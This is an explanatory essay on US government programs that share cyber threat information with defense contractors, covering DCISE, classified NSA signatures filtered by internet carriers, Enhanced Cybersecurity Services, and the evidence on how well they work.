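# Cyber threat sharing between the US government and defense contractors: the programs, their record, and their use for AI developers

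## Defense contractors and what threat sharing means

Cyber threat sharing is the exchange of information about attacks on computer networks among organizations that expect to face the same attackers. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began such an exchange in 2007 with the companies that build its weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks, and the Department of Homeland Security later added their own programs. All of these programs exist because an intelligence agency sometimes learns of an attack before it starts, and a company that has just been attacked has evidence that other companies could use. It is harder to establish whether sharing this information does much to prevent attacks. The question now matters to more than arms makers, because AI companies became defense contractors in 2025 and 2026.

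### Who the contractors are

These companies are collectively called the defense industrial base. *DC3 and the Defense Industrial Base*, a 2024 briefing by Kalka, the director of the Pentagon office that runs the exchange, quotes the official definition. It covers domestic and foreign organizations at every level that research, design, produce, deliver or maintain military systems and their parts, along with suppliers of software and other critical services. Nobody has an exact count, but NSA (2024) put the number above 100,000 companies. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the Pentagon's own estimate of over 200,000 suppliers, though that figure includes makers of noncombat goods such as batteries.

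A prime contractor holds the contract with the government. It buys major subsystems from large subcontractors, and they buy parts, electronics and raw materials from lower-tier firms, many of which never deal with the Pentagon. Roughly 50,000 companies are prime contractors, according to *The ‘Shrinking’ Defense Industrial Base*, a 2025 journal article, and small contractors make up most of the industrial base. The primes people usually have in mind are the largest aerospace and weapons companies, whose number fell from 51 to 5 after the early 1990s, by a Pentagon count in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. CNAS (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes the lowest-tier firms as privately held, thinly capitalized and dependent on a handful of contracts.

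The government often knows little about these lower tiers. For example, Pentagon analysts are interested in about 40,000 parts of the F-35 fighter. By April 2025, they knew the country of origin for first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of them. Officials told GAO that they had this information for less than 10 percent of all firms supplying components and raw materials. GAO was studying dependence on foreign parts, not hacking, but the gap probably affects threat sharing too, because an agency cannot warn a supplier it doesn't know exists.

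### What attackers want from an office network

Contractors do their classified work on separate, government-approved systems. They keep everything else, which is a large amount, on ordinary company networks. Kalka notes that the Pentagon has to give companies sensitive but unclassified information because they could not do the work without it. Much of this is controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, which the law or a contract requires companies to protect.

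From January 2020 to February 2022, the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA watched Russian state hackers target cleared contractors, which are companies with government approval to hold classified information. The agencies' joint report, *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), says the hackers broke into large and small firms, stayed in some networks for at least six months, and took hundreds of documents in one 2021 case. None of the material the agencies described was classified, but it gave Russia insight into weapons development schedules, vehicle specifications and plans for communications systems. This was partly because employees discuss research results and funding in everyday email. Messages about why a project is running late, for example, can be private even when the contract award is public.

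The hackers mostly used ordinary methods, such as guessing passwords, sending deceptive emails, and exploiting software flaws that the company had not yet patched. Some of the intrusions involved no malicious software, and in those cases the agencies thought the hackers had probably logged in with stolen credentials. Threat sharing helps less against such intrusions because it works best when an attack leaves a distinctive trace that others can look for.

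### Indicators and signatures

Such a trace is called an indicator. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, the federal standards institute's handbook on the subject, define it as a technical artifact suggesting that an attack is coming, is under way or has already happened. Typical examples are

- the domain name of a website that delivers malicious software,
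- the internet address of a server from which attackers send commands to machines they have taken over,
- the subject line of a deceptive email,
- a file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents.

A signature is a pattern that a filter uses to recognize malicious code or traffic. The simplest signatures match a single indicator, such as a connection to a listed address. A more elaborate one might match the distinctive way a piece of malware formats messages to its server, so it would still work after the attackers moved the server. Knowledge of how a group behaves, known as its tactics, techniques and procedures, stays useful even longer, but a filter cannot always act on it and an analyst usually has to.

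### The path of one domain

Suppose that hackers working for a foreign state register the domain rotor-bids.example on a Monday. They plan to email engineers at aerospace suppliers a link to a fake bidding site whose login page will collect passwords. On Wednesday an NSA analyst finds the domain in an intercepted conversation between two of the hackers. The analyst's report is highly classified mainly because it reveals that the NSA can listen to those two people, not because it contains the domain name.

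The agency can now keep the report to itself, brief contractors who hold clearances, declassify the domain outright, or issue a tear line, a reduced version of the report that gives the substance without the sources and methods behind it. The term comes from paper reports, where the releasable text stood below a line and a reader could tear it off. Here the tear line might read, "A foreign state actor is likely to use rotor-bids.example against US aerospace suppliers. Recipients should block the domain and search their records for it."

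ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this step. As a general rule, reports containing threat information should have a tear line when they are first issued, but the exceptions are wide. An agency may leave out anything that identifies a source, anything a foreign partner supplied under restrictions, and "sensitive compartmented information", a category that covers much signals intelligence. A tear line may also remain classified at a lower level. If the domain is missing, another intelligence office can ask for it. The originating agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, which requires an imminent threat and a written justification. The agency may refuse but must give reasons, and the requester may appeal to the agency's head.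 Unresolved disputes can go to the Director of National Intelligence.

Suppose another office makes its request on Friday. An answer is due on Saturday if the request counts as urgent, but may take a week if it counts as routine. The hackers send their emails on the second Wednesday, so a routine answer could arrive after they have had the passwords for two days.

Once cleared for release, the domain goes to a distributor. For contractors this is often DCISE, the office within the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) that runs the exchange day to day. A person or program at the receiving company then has to confirm that the message is genuine, extract the domain and decide how urgent it is relative to other incoming messages. Johnson and colleagues describe how the company can use the domain. It can add the domain to its filter. When an engineer clicks the link, the engineer's computer asks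 for the numerical address behind the name, the filter finds the name on its list, and the connection fails. The company can also search its old logs to find out whether anyone visited the domain before the warning came. A company that trusts the source will often block the domain at once, while one that cannot risk blocking a legitimate site by mistake may set its systems only to raise an alarm.

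### The path back

One supplier that was slow to install the update searches its logs and finds that a workstation connected to rotor-bids.example on Wednesday afternoon. Its technicians examine the machine and find an unfamiliar program that has been sending data to a second domain.

If the incident touched protected defense information, the company has 72 hours from discovery to tell the Pentagon what it can. According to DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview*, the report form covers the contracts and weapons programs involved, the technique, the outcome and a narrative of events. The company submits malicious files separately through a secure portal for analysis. Members of the voluntary program may also report less serious activity, such as a deceptive email that nobody opened or a stranger scanning their network for weak points. DCISE combines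 such reports with government and open sources, then sends out the resulting indicators without identifying the company. Other suppliers can now block the second domain, even if they have never seen the first. In a similar real case that NSA describes, tips from several companies led the agency to hackers probing contractors' networks, and it alerted the targets before any compromise was detectable.

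Anonymity encourages companies to report, since a breach is embarrassing and may worry customers. But Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients tend to trust an unnamed source less, and may be unable to tell whether two reports of the same domain come from two victims or from one victim whose report reached them by two routes.

### Why indicators spoil

Domains are cheap, and attackers discard them. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes a scoring model in which an indicator's weight falls over time, because attackers move to other machines or change their approach once defenders clean up the ones in use. Somebody also has to check the alarms that old indicators raise, and a recycled address may by now belong to an innocent business. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) used more than a year of traffic from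 a real network to work out when it is worth dropping an indicator after a fixed period. The answer depended on how harmful a missed attack is compared with the burden of continued monitoring. A maker of missile parts would presumably consider a missed attack more harmful than a furniture store would.

Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, examined 1.52 million malicious domains that first appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service, between January and May 2026. They classed 89 percent as created by attackers. Among those with usable dates, security tools had caught 7.4 percent within a day of registration and 29.9 percent within a week. For about three in ten, then, the time from registration to public detection was no longer than an agency may take to handle a routine tear line request. Attackers also buy domains in bulk,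 with the largest batch being 2,168 through one registrar on one day, so losing a single domain costs them very little.

These numbers come mostly from ordinary crime, and a patient espionage group may well behave differently. They also record when a domain was detected, rather than when its owners stopped using it. Half of the domains were at least 60 days old when public tools flagged them, however, so an agency that knew of one in its first week would have had valuable information to share.

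### Why an agency hesitates

Releasing a domain eventually alerts the attackers that someone has found it. They may register another. They may also ask how it was found, change their phones, and shut off a source that took years to build and would have revealed many more domains. Security specialists call it threat shifting when an adversary adjusts to the defenses it perceives. Even careful recipients can alert the attackers by accident. Johnson and colleagues mention sharing rules that forbid members to look up a suspect domain, since the lookup might alert its owner.

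If the agency withholds the domain, the harm is more obvious because the engineers click the link. The source may stay valuable for years, while the domain may be worthless in a month, so an agency that waits until release feels safe will tend to release information that is no longer useful.

Sharing the domain in classified form works badly for most companies. Clearances take time and money, and employees who are not US citizens cannot get them. Contractors also need the indicator in filters on their unclassified networks, and a classified indicator cannot simply be put there. Federal departments have the same trouble among themselves. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies, Commerce and Justice reported having no means of moving indicators from classified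 sources onto their unclassified systems. The Treasury complained that declassified indicators often arrived without context. If recipients aren't told who uses a domain, or since when, they have to guess how seriously to take it.

### The programs and how to judge them

The government has tried several arrangements for getting around these difficulties. In the table, "DIB" stands for defense industrial base.

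| Program | Started | Operator | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIB Cybersecurity Program | 2007 | Pentagon, through DCISE | Voluntary two-way exchange of threat information; malware analysis |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | 2011 as a pilot; closed December 2023 | Homeland Security | Classified indicators for approved internet and security providers, who used them to protect paying customers |
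| Reporting clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | 2013 | Pentagon; reports go to DCISE | Mandatory incident reports from contractors |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | 2016 | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Free automatic feed of unclassified indicators, open to all industries |
| Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | 2020 | NSA | Free security services and intelligence for contractors |

Contractors also share information with each other through the National Defense ISAC, a member-run information sharing and analysis center. Many buy threat intelligence (reports and indicators) from private security companies.

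Johnson and colleagues want a threat indicator to be timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. Those qualities are a reasonable start for judging a single indicator, such as a domain name, but a sharing program has to pass further tests. The first is whether companies join. A membership figure means little without the total number of contractors and a breakdown of which ones are missing, because a program could enroll every large contractor and still leave out the small suppliers that make their parts.

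The information must also be new to the companies that receive it, arrive in time and come in a form they can use. A domain that a contractor's commercial supplier listed last week adds nothing, even if the government learned of it from a secret source. The inspectors general counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible", a definition that doesn't consider when the attackers were active. The Treasury's security center told them that information from CISA had come several weeks or months after the attackers were active.

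The hardest test of a sharing program is whether it stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If forty contractors' filters block rotor-bids.example 9,000 times, most of those blocks could come from one infected machine trying again every few minutes. Some of the emails would have landed in a spam folder anyway, and some of the engineers would have noticed the odd address. The 9,000 blocks might have prevented thirty breaches or none. Comparing breaches at member companies with breaches at similar companies outside the program would give better evidence, but it would still be shaky because the firms that volunteer probably had better security to begin with.

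## The Pentagon's first voluntary agreements, 2007 to 2012

The Pentagon launched its program for exchanging cyber threat information with contractors in September 2007, after its leaders realized that hackers were targeting the companies as well as the government. The program stayed out of the news until Nextgov's *Defense contractors receive classified information on hacker threats* (2009) described it. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese military had broken into a Pentagon network in June 2007, and Forbes reported that the same spies might have been searching large contractors' systems for more than a year. Spies also stole design information for the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, from companies working on it. Those thefts began as early as 2007 and overlapped with the program's first months. Participants said that no single incident had led to the program, and Robert Lentz,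 the Pentagon official who oversaw it, described a general rise in attacks.

Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said in an August 2011 speech that intruders had taken terabytes of data from defense companies over the previous decade, Miles reports in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. Some of the data was mundane, such as the specifications for small tank parts, but a great deal concerned aircraft electronics, surveillance technology and satellite communications.

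Companies and the government took a year to agree on terms for exchanging information in confidence. In mid-2008 the Pentagon gave the chief executives of the biggest defense firms temporary clearances and told them, in a secure room, about successful attacks on the government and on their own companies. James Lewis, a security expert who knew about the meeting, described the executives as shaken by what they heard.

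Official accounts give two starting dates, probably because of the year of legal work. Pentagon officials count from 2007, while the DoD Cyber Crime Center said in an announcement that companies began joining in 2008, with 16 partners. Many of the early members were large cleared contractors. By April 2009 the program had 30 members. Raytheon and Northrop Grumman confirmed that they belonged, but some executives at other firms feared that hackers would try harder if they knew the military was helping to protect a company's network.

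Every two weeks the Pentagon briefed the members on weaknesses in computer networks and on specific threats, using material from the NSA and other agencies. It gave them an unclassified report that executives could pass to their technicians, and a classified report that supplied the context. The hackers in the rotor-bids.example case could have finished before the next briefing unless the Pentagon sent urgent warnings in between.

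### DCISE and the 2012 rule

DCISE, which runs the exchange, traces its partnerships to those first 16 companies. Two orders made it permanent in early 2010. In January the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cyber Security/Information Assurance (CS/IA) Activities* (2010) made the program standing policy and required the Pentagon to maintain DCISE and the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to support it. In March the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent (EA) for the DoD Cyber Crime Center (DC3)* (2010) placed DC3 within the Air Force and made it responsible for running DCISE. DC3 was a sensible host because its forensic laboratory could analyze malicious software.

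On May 11, 2012, the Department of Defense (2012) opened the program to other cleared contractors by issuing an interim rule, 32 CFR Part 236, that let any company meeting its conditions apply. The Pentagon put the rule into effect before hearing public comments, arguing that eligible companies could not receive its warnings until the rule was in force. Twelve respondents then sent fifty comments, which changed very little. Most of the Pentagon's replies, printed with the final rule, end with "No change is made to the rule" (Federal Register, 2013).

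### The Framework Agreement

Each company that joins signs a standard contract with the government called the Framework Agreement. One commenter wanted the Pentagon to release it for public review. The Pentagon answered that the agreement was simply the federal rule "converted into an agreement format". The rule therefore gives the agreement's main terms, although the agreement may add others.

Both sides promise to share security information promptly and as fully as possible. The company must report any incident involving covered defense information on its network within 72 hours of discovering it. Such information includes restricted technical data and export-controlled information. The company may choose whether to report lesser incidents, supply further details later or help the government assess the damage. Before sharing anything, it must review its practices to make sure they are legal,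 since the evidence may include employees' private messages. Under the rule, the government "shall share" threat information, but there is no set amount or deadline.

A company may use that information only to protect defense information, and only on systems in the United States that handle it. Read literally, this would stop an aircraft maker from using a Pentagon warning to protect a separate network for its airliner business. The company may not sell the information or build it into a product. It may ignore a warning, but if it acts on one, it does so at its own risk and expense, so a company that blocks a legitimate customer by mistake bears the loss.

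Inside the company, only US citizens who need the information may see it, and the company must be able to encrypt it when sharing it. The 2012 rule counted people as citizens only if they held a US passport, but the Pentagon dropped that requirement in 2013. A company can ask for exceptions for foreign employees and overseas systems.

A contractor may not share the information outside the company without the government's written permission. A contractor that pays another firm to run its security can request permission to share it with that firm, which must then accept the same restrictions. The rule makes no general exception for suppliers. If hackers are attacking both a prime contractor and one of its small suppliers, the prime needs permission before it can forward the Pentagon's warning, even to someone with a clearance.

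Either side may reduce or end its participation at any time. A company that leaves, or whose clearance falls below Secret, must return or destroy the government's information, as the government directs. After a company leaves, both sides must continue to protect what they learned from each other.

### The handling of one report

Suppose that in late 2012 a member company that makes helicopter gearboxes receives an email with an infected attachment, and its mail filter blocks it. No defense information is at risk, so the company doesn't have to report the email. But an analyst at the company thinks other helicopter suppliers may be getting it too, and fills in DCISE's standard form, though a phone call or fax would also be accepted. The Pentagon estimated that each report took seven hours of work, including searches of the company's records, and expected about five reports a year from each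 member.

The company also sends in the attachment. A 2012 Department of Defense privacy notice says DC3's staff analyze such reports for threats and weaknesses and develop ways to respond. They might, for example, run a malicious file on an isolated machine and record which server it tries to contact. Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing* (2014) describes the result as an analysis plus "machine-readable indicators" that detail how an intrusion happened. If the email had led to a theft, DC3 could also have sent its findings to a Pentagon office that works out what an adversary has learned about a weapon.

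DCISE must then remove anything that identifies the company. Besides the company's name, the rule protects facts that identify it when combined, such as a program description and the location of a plant. If the email mentions a gearbox that only one company makes, DCISE must also remove the model number. This makes the warning less informative, because the model number could have told other suppliers which helicopter the hackers were interested in.

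The finished product goes to all the partners. According to a May 2012 Department of Defense fact sheet, they receive unclassified indicators and related classified context, and each company decides whether to add the indicators to its own filters. The failed attack on the gearbox company was worth reporting because, as Kalka points out, activity that one firewall blocks may get past others.

### Why rivals wanted anonymity

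Some of the partners receiving that warning compete with the gearbox company. Kalka's list of participants includes market competitors, joint-development partners and suppliers. A rival that learned of a break-in could mention it to a customer, or tell investors that its own security was better. Nextgov noted in 2009 that corporate leaders had long avoided telling the government about weaknesses because they feared bad press and lost business. According to the 2012 rule, disclosure could do a company "substantial competitive harm."

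The contractors' most important customer, however, is the Pentagon, and DCISE knows who sent each report, so the agreement can only promise to limit how the government shares and uses the reports. The government may show identifying information only to its own personnel and to support contractors who have accepted confidentiality duties. If someone requests the records under the Freedom of Information Act, it will claim the exemptions available and notify the company. Participation is not supposed to help or hurt anyone competing for a contract. But under another clause, none of the program's restrictions limit law enforcement, counterintelligence or other national security activities. A company that reports a break-in caused by its own carelessness therefore has no guarantee that the report will stay with DCISE.

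The ACLU (2012) objected that the protections for personal information and private communications appeared only in a separate privacy assessment, which the Pentagon could change without public notice, and asked for them to be written into the rule itself. The Pentagon referred commenters to the assessment and did not change the rule.

Contractors' trust seems to have improved anyway. In 2014 a Pentagon official told an industry audience that contractors had become less nervous about what sharing might do to their profits. The official had an interest in saying so, but the program had also kept growing.

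### Who could not join

To sign the agreement in 2012, a company needed

- a Pentagon-approved digital certificate, for exchanging encrypted unclassified messages,
- a facility clearance, with approval to store material classified Secret,
- a communications security account, for work with government encryption,
- access to the Pentagon's secure telephone and data systems,
- a computer system that handled covered defense information.

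The clearance requirement was a more serious obstacle than the certificate. A small shop that cuts parts from controlled drawings may never handle a classified document, so it has no reason to hold a clearance, even though hackers may want its drawings. The program therefore turned away companies that had only unclassified networks, although it existed to protect such networks.

Some commenters asked whether these conditions made the program "under inclusive or overly restrictive". The Pentagon replied that the conditions protected the information it gave out. This is a good reason to keep classified context from uncleared firms, but a weaker one for withholding unclassified indicators. Another commenter proposed lifting the sharing limits on non-sensitive government information, but the Pentagon refused, saying the information was typically sensitive. The Department of Defense (2015) later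 changed the conditions to let more companies in, but only cleared contractors could join until April 2024.

### What officials expected

In its paperwork estimates, the Pentagon assumed 250 participants in the first year of the new rule and 750 by the third. Even 750 would have been less than 1 percent of the more than 100,000 companies in the industrial base, although the large firms that joined first presumably held a much bigger share of the sensitive designs. It is unclear how many companies joined in those years. Nextgov reported 2,650 contractors in 2014, but DC3 announced its thousandth partner only later. Nextgov's figure may have been a count of eligible companies.

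Officials mainly hoped that companies would defend themselves better and that the Pentagon would find out what thieves had taken and be able to limit the harm. The second aim was easier to meet because it did not depend on stopping attacks. For example, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2011 that intruders had stolen 24,000 files from one contractor that March, and that the Pentagon was considering whether to redesign a weapon as a result. Lynn would not identify the weapon. The contractor's name is also secret, so the case doesn't show whether members were safer than other firms.

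Early judgments of the program were favorable but offered little evidence. The official 2010 plan for protecting the defense industry, available from CISA, listed the program among the "positive results" of cooperation in the sector, in effect counting its existence as an achievement. In 2012 Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter spoke of "the success of this program" in an announcement that appears in Dark Reading's *DoD announces expansion of defense industrial base voluntary cybersecurity information sharing activities*. The final rule in 2013 mentions a government evaluation but reports only its conclusion that the program "contributes to the safeguarding of DoD information," and gives no count of the attacks members had stopped.

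The officials closest to the program were often more candid about its limits. One said in 2014 that the Pentagon's own indicators were "not always terribly useful" to contractors, because the same hackers might use slightly different tactics against companies. The official thought contractors were very good at finding attackers on their own and passing on what they found. Lentz was open to binding rules. *Mo' Money* (Sprenger, 2009) reports that he told a House subcommittee that contractors were asking for higher data security standards.

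In June 2011, Lynn said that existing measures had slowed the theft of information from defense companies but had not stopped it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lynn outlines new cybersecurity effort*. The Pentagon had therefore begun a separate trial the month before, in which it gave classified NSA signatures to a few contractors or their internet providers.

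## Classified NSA signatures on commercial networks, 2011 onward

The trial worked around the rule that keeps classified signatures out of filters on contractors' unclassified networks. A contractor's traffic also passes through its internet provider, and a large provider can afford a guarded room, cleared staff and separate equipment. If the provider filters the traffic there, the contractor gets the protection without holding the signatures.

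AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink set out to use classified NSA signatures to protect 15 contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, CSC and SAIC, as Nakashima (2011) reported in *NSA allies with Internet carriers to thwart cyber attacks against defense firms*. Other counts range from 17 to about 20 companies, perhaps because some include the carriers.

The trial took at least a year to arrange because the Justice Department worried about breaking the laws against government surveillance of private internet traffic, the carriers and contractors worried about lawsuits, and the NSA worried that hackers would obtain the signatures used to detect them. The carriers also had to pay for their own preparations, which industry officials said cost millions of dollars. Some carriers already sold similar filtering based on their own threat data, so the NSA's main contribution was its classified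 signatures.

### The two filters

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the National Cyber Security Division Joint Cybersecurity Services* (2012) identifies the trial's two countermeasures as email filtering and "DNS sinkholing". DNS, the domain name system, is the directory computers use to look up website names.

The email filter scans messages before they reach the contractor. If an attachment, link or piece of code matches a signature, the carrier quarantines the message before anyone at the company can open it. If rotor-bids.example were on the secret list, the carrier would quarantine the hackers' invitation to the fake bidding site.

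Sinkholing targets malicious software that is already inside a network. Suppose an engineer picks up an infected file elsewhere and opens it at work. The program looks up the domain of its owners' server to get instructions. The carrier recognizes the domain and sends the connection to a harmless server, the sinkhole. The program is still on the engineer's machine, but it can no longer use that domain to receive instructions or send out files. The carrier also learns that the customer has an infected machine. According to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* (2013), the carrier sees only the details of the lookup, not the contents of the message the program would have sent.

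Both filters recognize only known threats, and sinkholing also fails when a program contacts a numerical address directly, because no lookup takes place. Neither filter stops an intruder who logs in like an employee, as happened at Lockheed in the month the trial began. Hackers compromised the SecurID tokens from the security firm RSA that Lockheed employees used to log in, then got into the company's computers. Lockheed said that the intruders had not compromised any customer, program or employee data.

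### Keeping the NSA out of the traffic

The government supplied the signatures, and the carriers did the filtering. Officials said the NSA would neither filter the traffic directly nor receive the malicious code the carriers caught. Lynn promised that the government would not be "monitoring, intercepting or storing any private-sector communications". Nakashima reports that James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the design "an elegant solution" to the problem of using the NSA's expertise without domestic surveillance. But he wanted guarantees before anyone extended it.

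Federal wiretap law forbids intercepting electronic communications without a court order or the consent of one of the parties. The companies in the program therefore had to make sure that their users had agreed to the monitoring.

Because of this separation, the NSA could spend months supplying secret signatures without learning whether they had caught anything. Contractors could tell the agency's Threat Operations Center how well the signatures had worked, but they didn't have to.

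### The Carnegie Mellon evaluation

The Pentagon commissioned a study of the trial from Carnegie Mellon University and gave it to Congress in January 2012, but did not release it publicly. The Washington Post reported the main findings, which are still available in the Benton Institute's excerpt, *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, and in a summary by ExecutiveGov. Most of the study's design is therefore unknown to outsiders, including how long the researchers counted attacks, what they treated as a single case, and whether every contractor gave them records.

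The researchers concluded that internet carriers could be trusted with NSA data and that the filtering could work without direct government monitoring. But they found that the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages, and in many cases added nothing to what the companies could have blocked on their own. Of the 52 cases of malicious activity the carriers detected, only two were detected using NSA data that the companies did not already have.

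Two of 52 cases is just under 4 percent. If the cases were a random sample of attacks on these companies, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 13 percent. They probably weren't random, since one hacking campaign can produce several cases, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even so, these numbers give little support to the idea that most of what the NSA's list caught was new to the biggest contractors.

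For smaller companies the share might have been much higher. The participants were among the best defended firms in the industry, and many large contractors had been getting Pentagon warnings for about three years. Some of the data they "already had" may have come from the NSA. If Lockheed, for example, received a domain through DCISE in March and its carrier received the same domain in June, the carrier's copy would add nothing. A machine shop outside the voluntary program would have had neither copy. The researchers thought companies with less mature defenses could benefit particularly. This is plausible, but few such companies can have been in a trial built around the largest contractors, so it is unclear how much of the conclusion came from measurement.

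A count of cases also ignores how serious each one was. Both might have been trivial, or one might have been the start of a long theft of aircraft designs, and catching that alone could justify the trial. The published findings don't compare the participants' breaches with those of similar companies outside the trial.

Lynn had been much more enthusiastic in his August 2011 speech, about halfway through what was meant to be a 90-day trial. Miles reports him as saying that the trial had already revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. These figures do not necessarily contradict the 52 cases, since hundreds of blocked emails may belong to a handful of campaigns, and a list can contain hundreds of new signatures of which only two ever match anything. But the blocked intrusions are a benefit of the trial only if the companies'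 existing defenses would not have stopped them, and the researchers found that this was seldom so. Lynn did not make that comparison in his speech, and he was already talking about bringing in more companies.

### From the trial to Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went ahead with a second pilot, announcing it in the same week that Congress received the study. In the pilot, planned for 180 days, DHS took over the relationship with the carriers while the Pentagon continued to deal with the contractors. DHS was a more natural choice than the Pentagon for a program that might one day cover power companies and banks. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Joint Cybersecurity Services Program (JCSP)* (2012) made the pilot permanent on the ground that it had met its goal of effectively sharing information with the carriers, which does not show that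 the program made anyone safer.

In February 2013 an executive order directed DHS to extend the program, by then called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), to all 16 sectors the government calls critical infrastructure, from dams to financial services.

Under ECS, the NSA would have passed the rotor-bids.example domain, still classified, to US-CERT, the computer emergency team at DHS. An analyst there would have checked that it was relevant and deleted any personal information unrelated to the threat. The team would then have tested it for false alarms and sent it over a classified link to the accredited providers, who would have turned it into a signature and run it against the traffic of customers who had bought the service. When a workstation at an aerospace supplier looked up the domain, the provider would have diverted the connection and alerted the supplier.

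The supplier never gets the list. CISA's *Detection and Prevention*, a later page from the agency that took over the program, describes ECS as "not a threat feed". Withholding the list keeps it secret, but the supplier cannot search its old logs for the domain, as it could after an unclassified warning. If someone at the company visited the fake site before the signature arrived, ECS would not reveal the visit.

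DHS learned even less, because it had no contract with the customers and did not deal with them. With a customer's permission, a provider could tell DHS the time of a match, the indicator involved and the customer's sector, but not the customer's name. DHS might learn that someone in the defense industry had looked up rotor-bids.example without knowing which company to call. DCISE knows which company to call because contractors report to it directly.

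### Becoming a provider

The indicators could be classified as high as Top Secret with additional restrictions, so DHS had to be sure that each provider could protect them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) describes the process. A candidate signed an agreement with DHS and then went through

- vetting of its facility and staff for security clearances,
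- an assessment of how it had designed and built the system that would hold the indicators,
- a formal decision by the government to accept whatever risk remained.

US-CERT would not send it anything until then. A company that wanted to protect only its own network could apply as an "operational implementer", but it had to meet the same requirements.

The process could take eight months, and the candidate had to pay for its own secure facility and network upgrades before it received any indicators to try on its network. Jenny Menna, a DHS official, told a federal advisory board in 2013 that about 54 companies had expressed interest. None had joined beyond the original 17 or so, according to Federal News Network's *DHS finds classified cyber sharing program slow to take off*. Participants were receiving one file of indicators a week.

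Menna also described an unclassified DHS program that was doing better. It had signed agreements with 45 companies and industry groups in 14 sectors and shared almost 20,000 indicators in roughly its first year. About 60 percent of the indicators came from the private sector. ECS sent information in one direction only, so it had no comparable source of new material.

### The July 2014 audit

The inspector general's auditors examined ECS between November 2013 and March 2014 and found that it had hardly spread. The organizations receiving the service in March came from only three of the 16 sectors (defense, energy and communications). By May 2014, 40 organizations were taking part. Even if all 40 had been defense contractors, they would have been fewer than one in 2,500 of the companies in the industrial base.

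Only two providers were operating, and DHS had not added another since taking full responsibility for the program in February 2013. They were presumably AT&T and CenturyLink, the only providers that an early DHS fact sheet, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, lists as contacts. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or protect their own networks, but most lacked the required security capabilities.

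The auditors blamed the slow growth partly on the vetting, which they considered necessary, and partly on weak publicity. DHS relied on the providers to find customers. Few potential customers knew about the service, and a provider had little reason to spend money on joining without more customers.

DHS sent the providers an average of 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One provider told the auditors that some were redundant, that the formatting was inconsistent, and that most of the information was unclassified and available from other sources. If the provider was right, companies were building secure rooms to receive information that they could mostly have gotten elsewhere.

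This was one provider's opinion, not based on a count, and a minority of the indicators could still have been valuable. But DHS could not refute it. US-CERT analysts were reviewing the classified indicators by hand and had no way to check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to ECS, even though the NSA's signatures had turned out to be mostly redundant for large contractors three years earlier.

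The early fact sheet quotes a more favorable opinion from an unnamed person, who found the data's timeliness "entirely appropriate". This person said that indicators often arrived on the same day as a report or the day after, and that they had covered two recent attacks on previously unknown software flaws. DHS chose the quotation to promote the program, so it probably deserves less weight than the complaint to the auditors. Both can be true, however, because an indicator may arrive promptly from DHS and also from a commercial supplier.

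DHS accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations. It promised more security experts for the vetting and a new publicity plan, and it showed the auditors that a system for managing classified indicators had been approved on May 16, 2014. It also defended some of the manual work as a privacy protection, because a person who reads each indicator can make sure that a filter won't block lawful messages.

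### Opening to everyone

In April 2015 Andy Ozment, the DHS official in charge of the program, asked a Senate subcommittee for $16.901 million for ECS. According to the *Testimony of Andy Ozment* (Ozment, 2015), the money would pay for more analysts and providers. It would come to more than $400,000 for each of the previous year's 40 participants, on top of what customers paid their providers. This comparison is crude because DHS expected the number of customers to grow.

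That June DHS opened ECS to companies of every size. Lockheed Martin, whose traffic the carriers had filtered in the first trial, became a provider itself, and Verizon was again listed as one. In January 2016 DHS announced a third service, netflow analysis. Netflow records show which addresses a network has exchanged traffic with. Providers could compare their customers' records with a government list of malicious numerical addresses, which helped close the gap that sinkholing had left. Unlike the other two services, netflow analysis raised an alarm but did not block traffic.

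### The privacy objections

Civil liberties groups had been suspicious of the filtering from the beginning. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested documents about the trial in July 2011 and sued DHS for them in March 2012. It questioned how anyone could detect malicious code in a message without first capturing it, which the wiretap law forbids unless an exception applies. EPIC said documents released in 2013 showed that the Pentagon had advised companies on how to "circumvent" that law. A more charitable description might be that the government told companies how to meet the law's consent requirement.

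EPIC also describes the NSA itself as filtering the traffic in the trial, which is not how officials described it. Consent is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because the law requires it from only one side of a communication. A contractor can make its employees agree to monitoring as a condition of using its network, but people who write to those employees from outside have not agreed to it.

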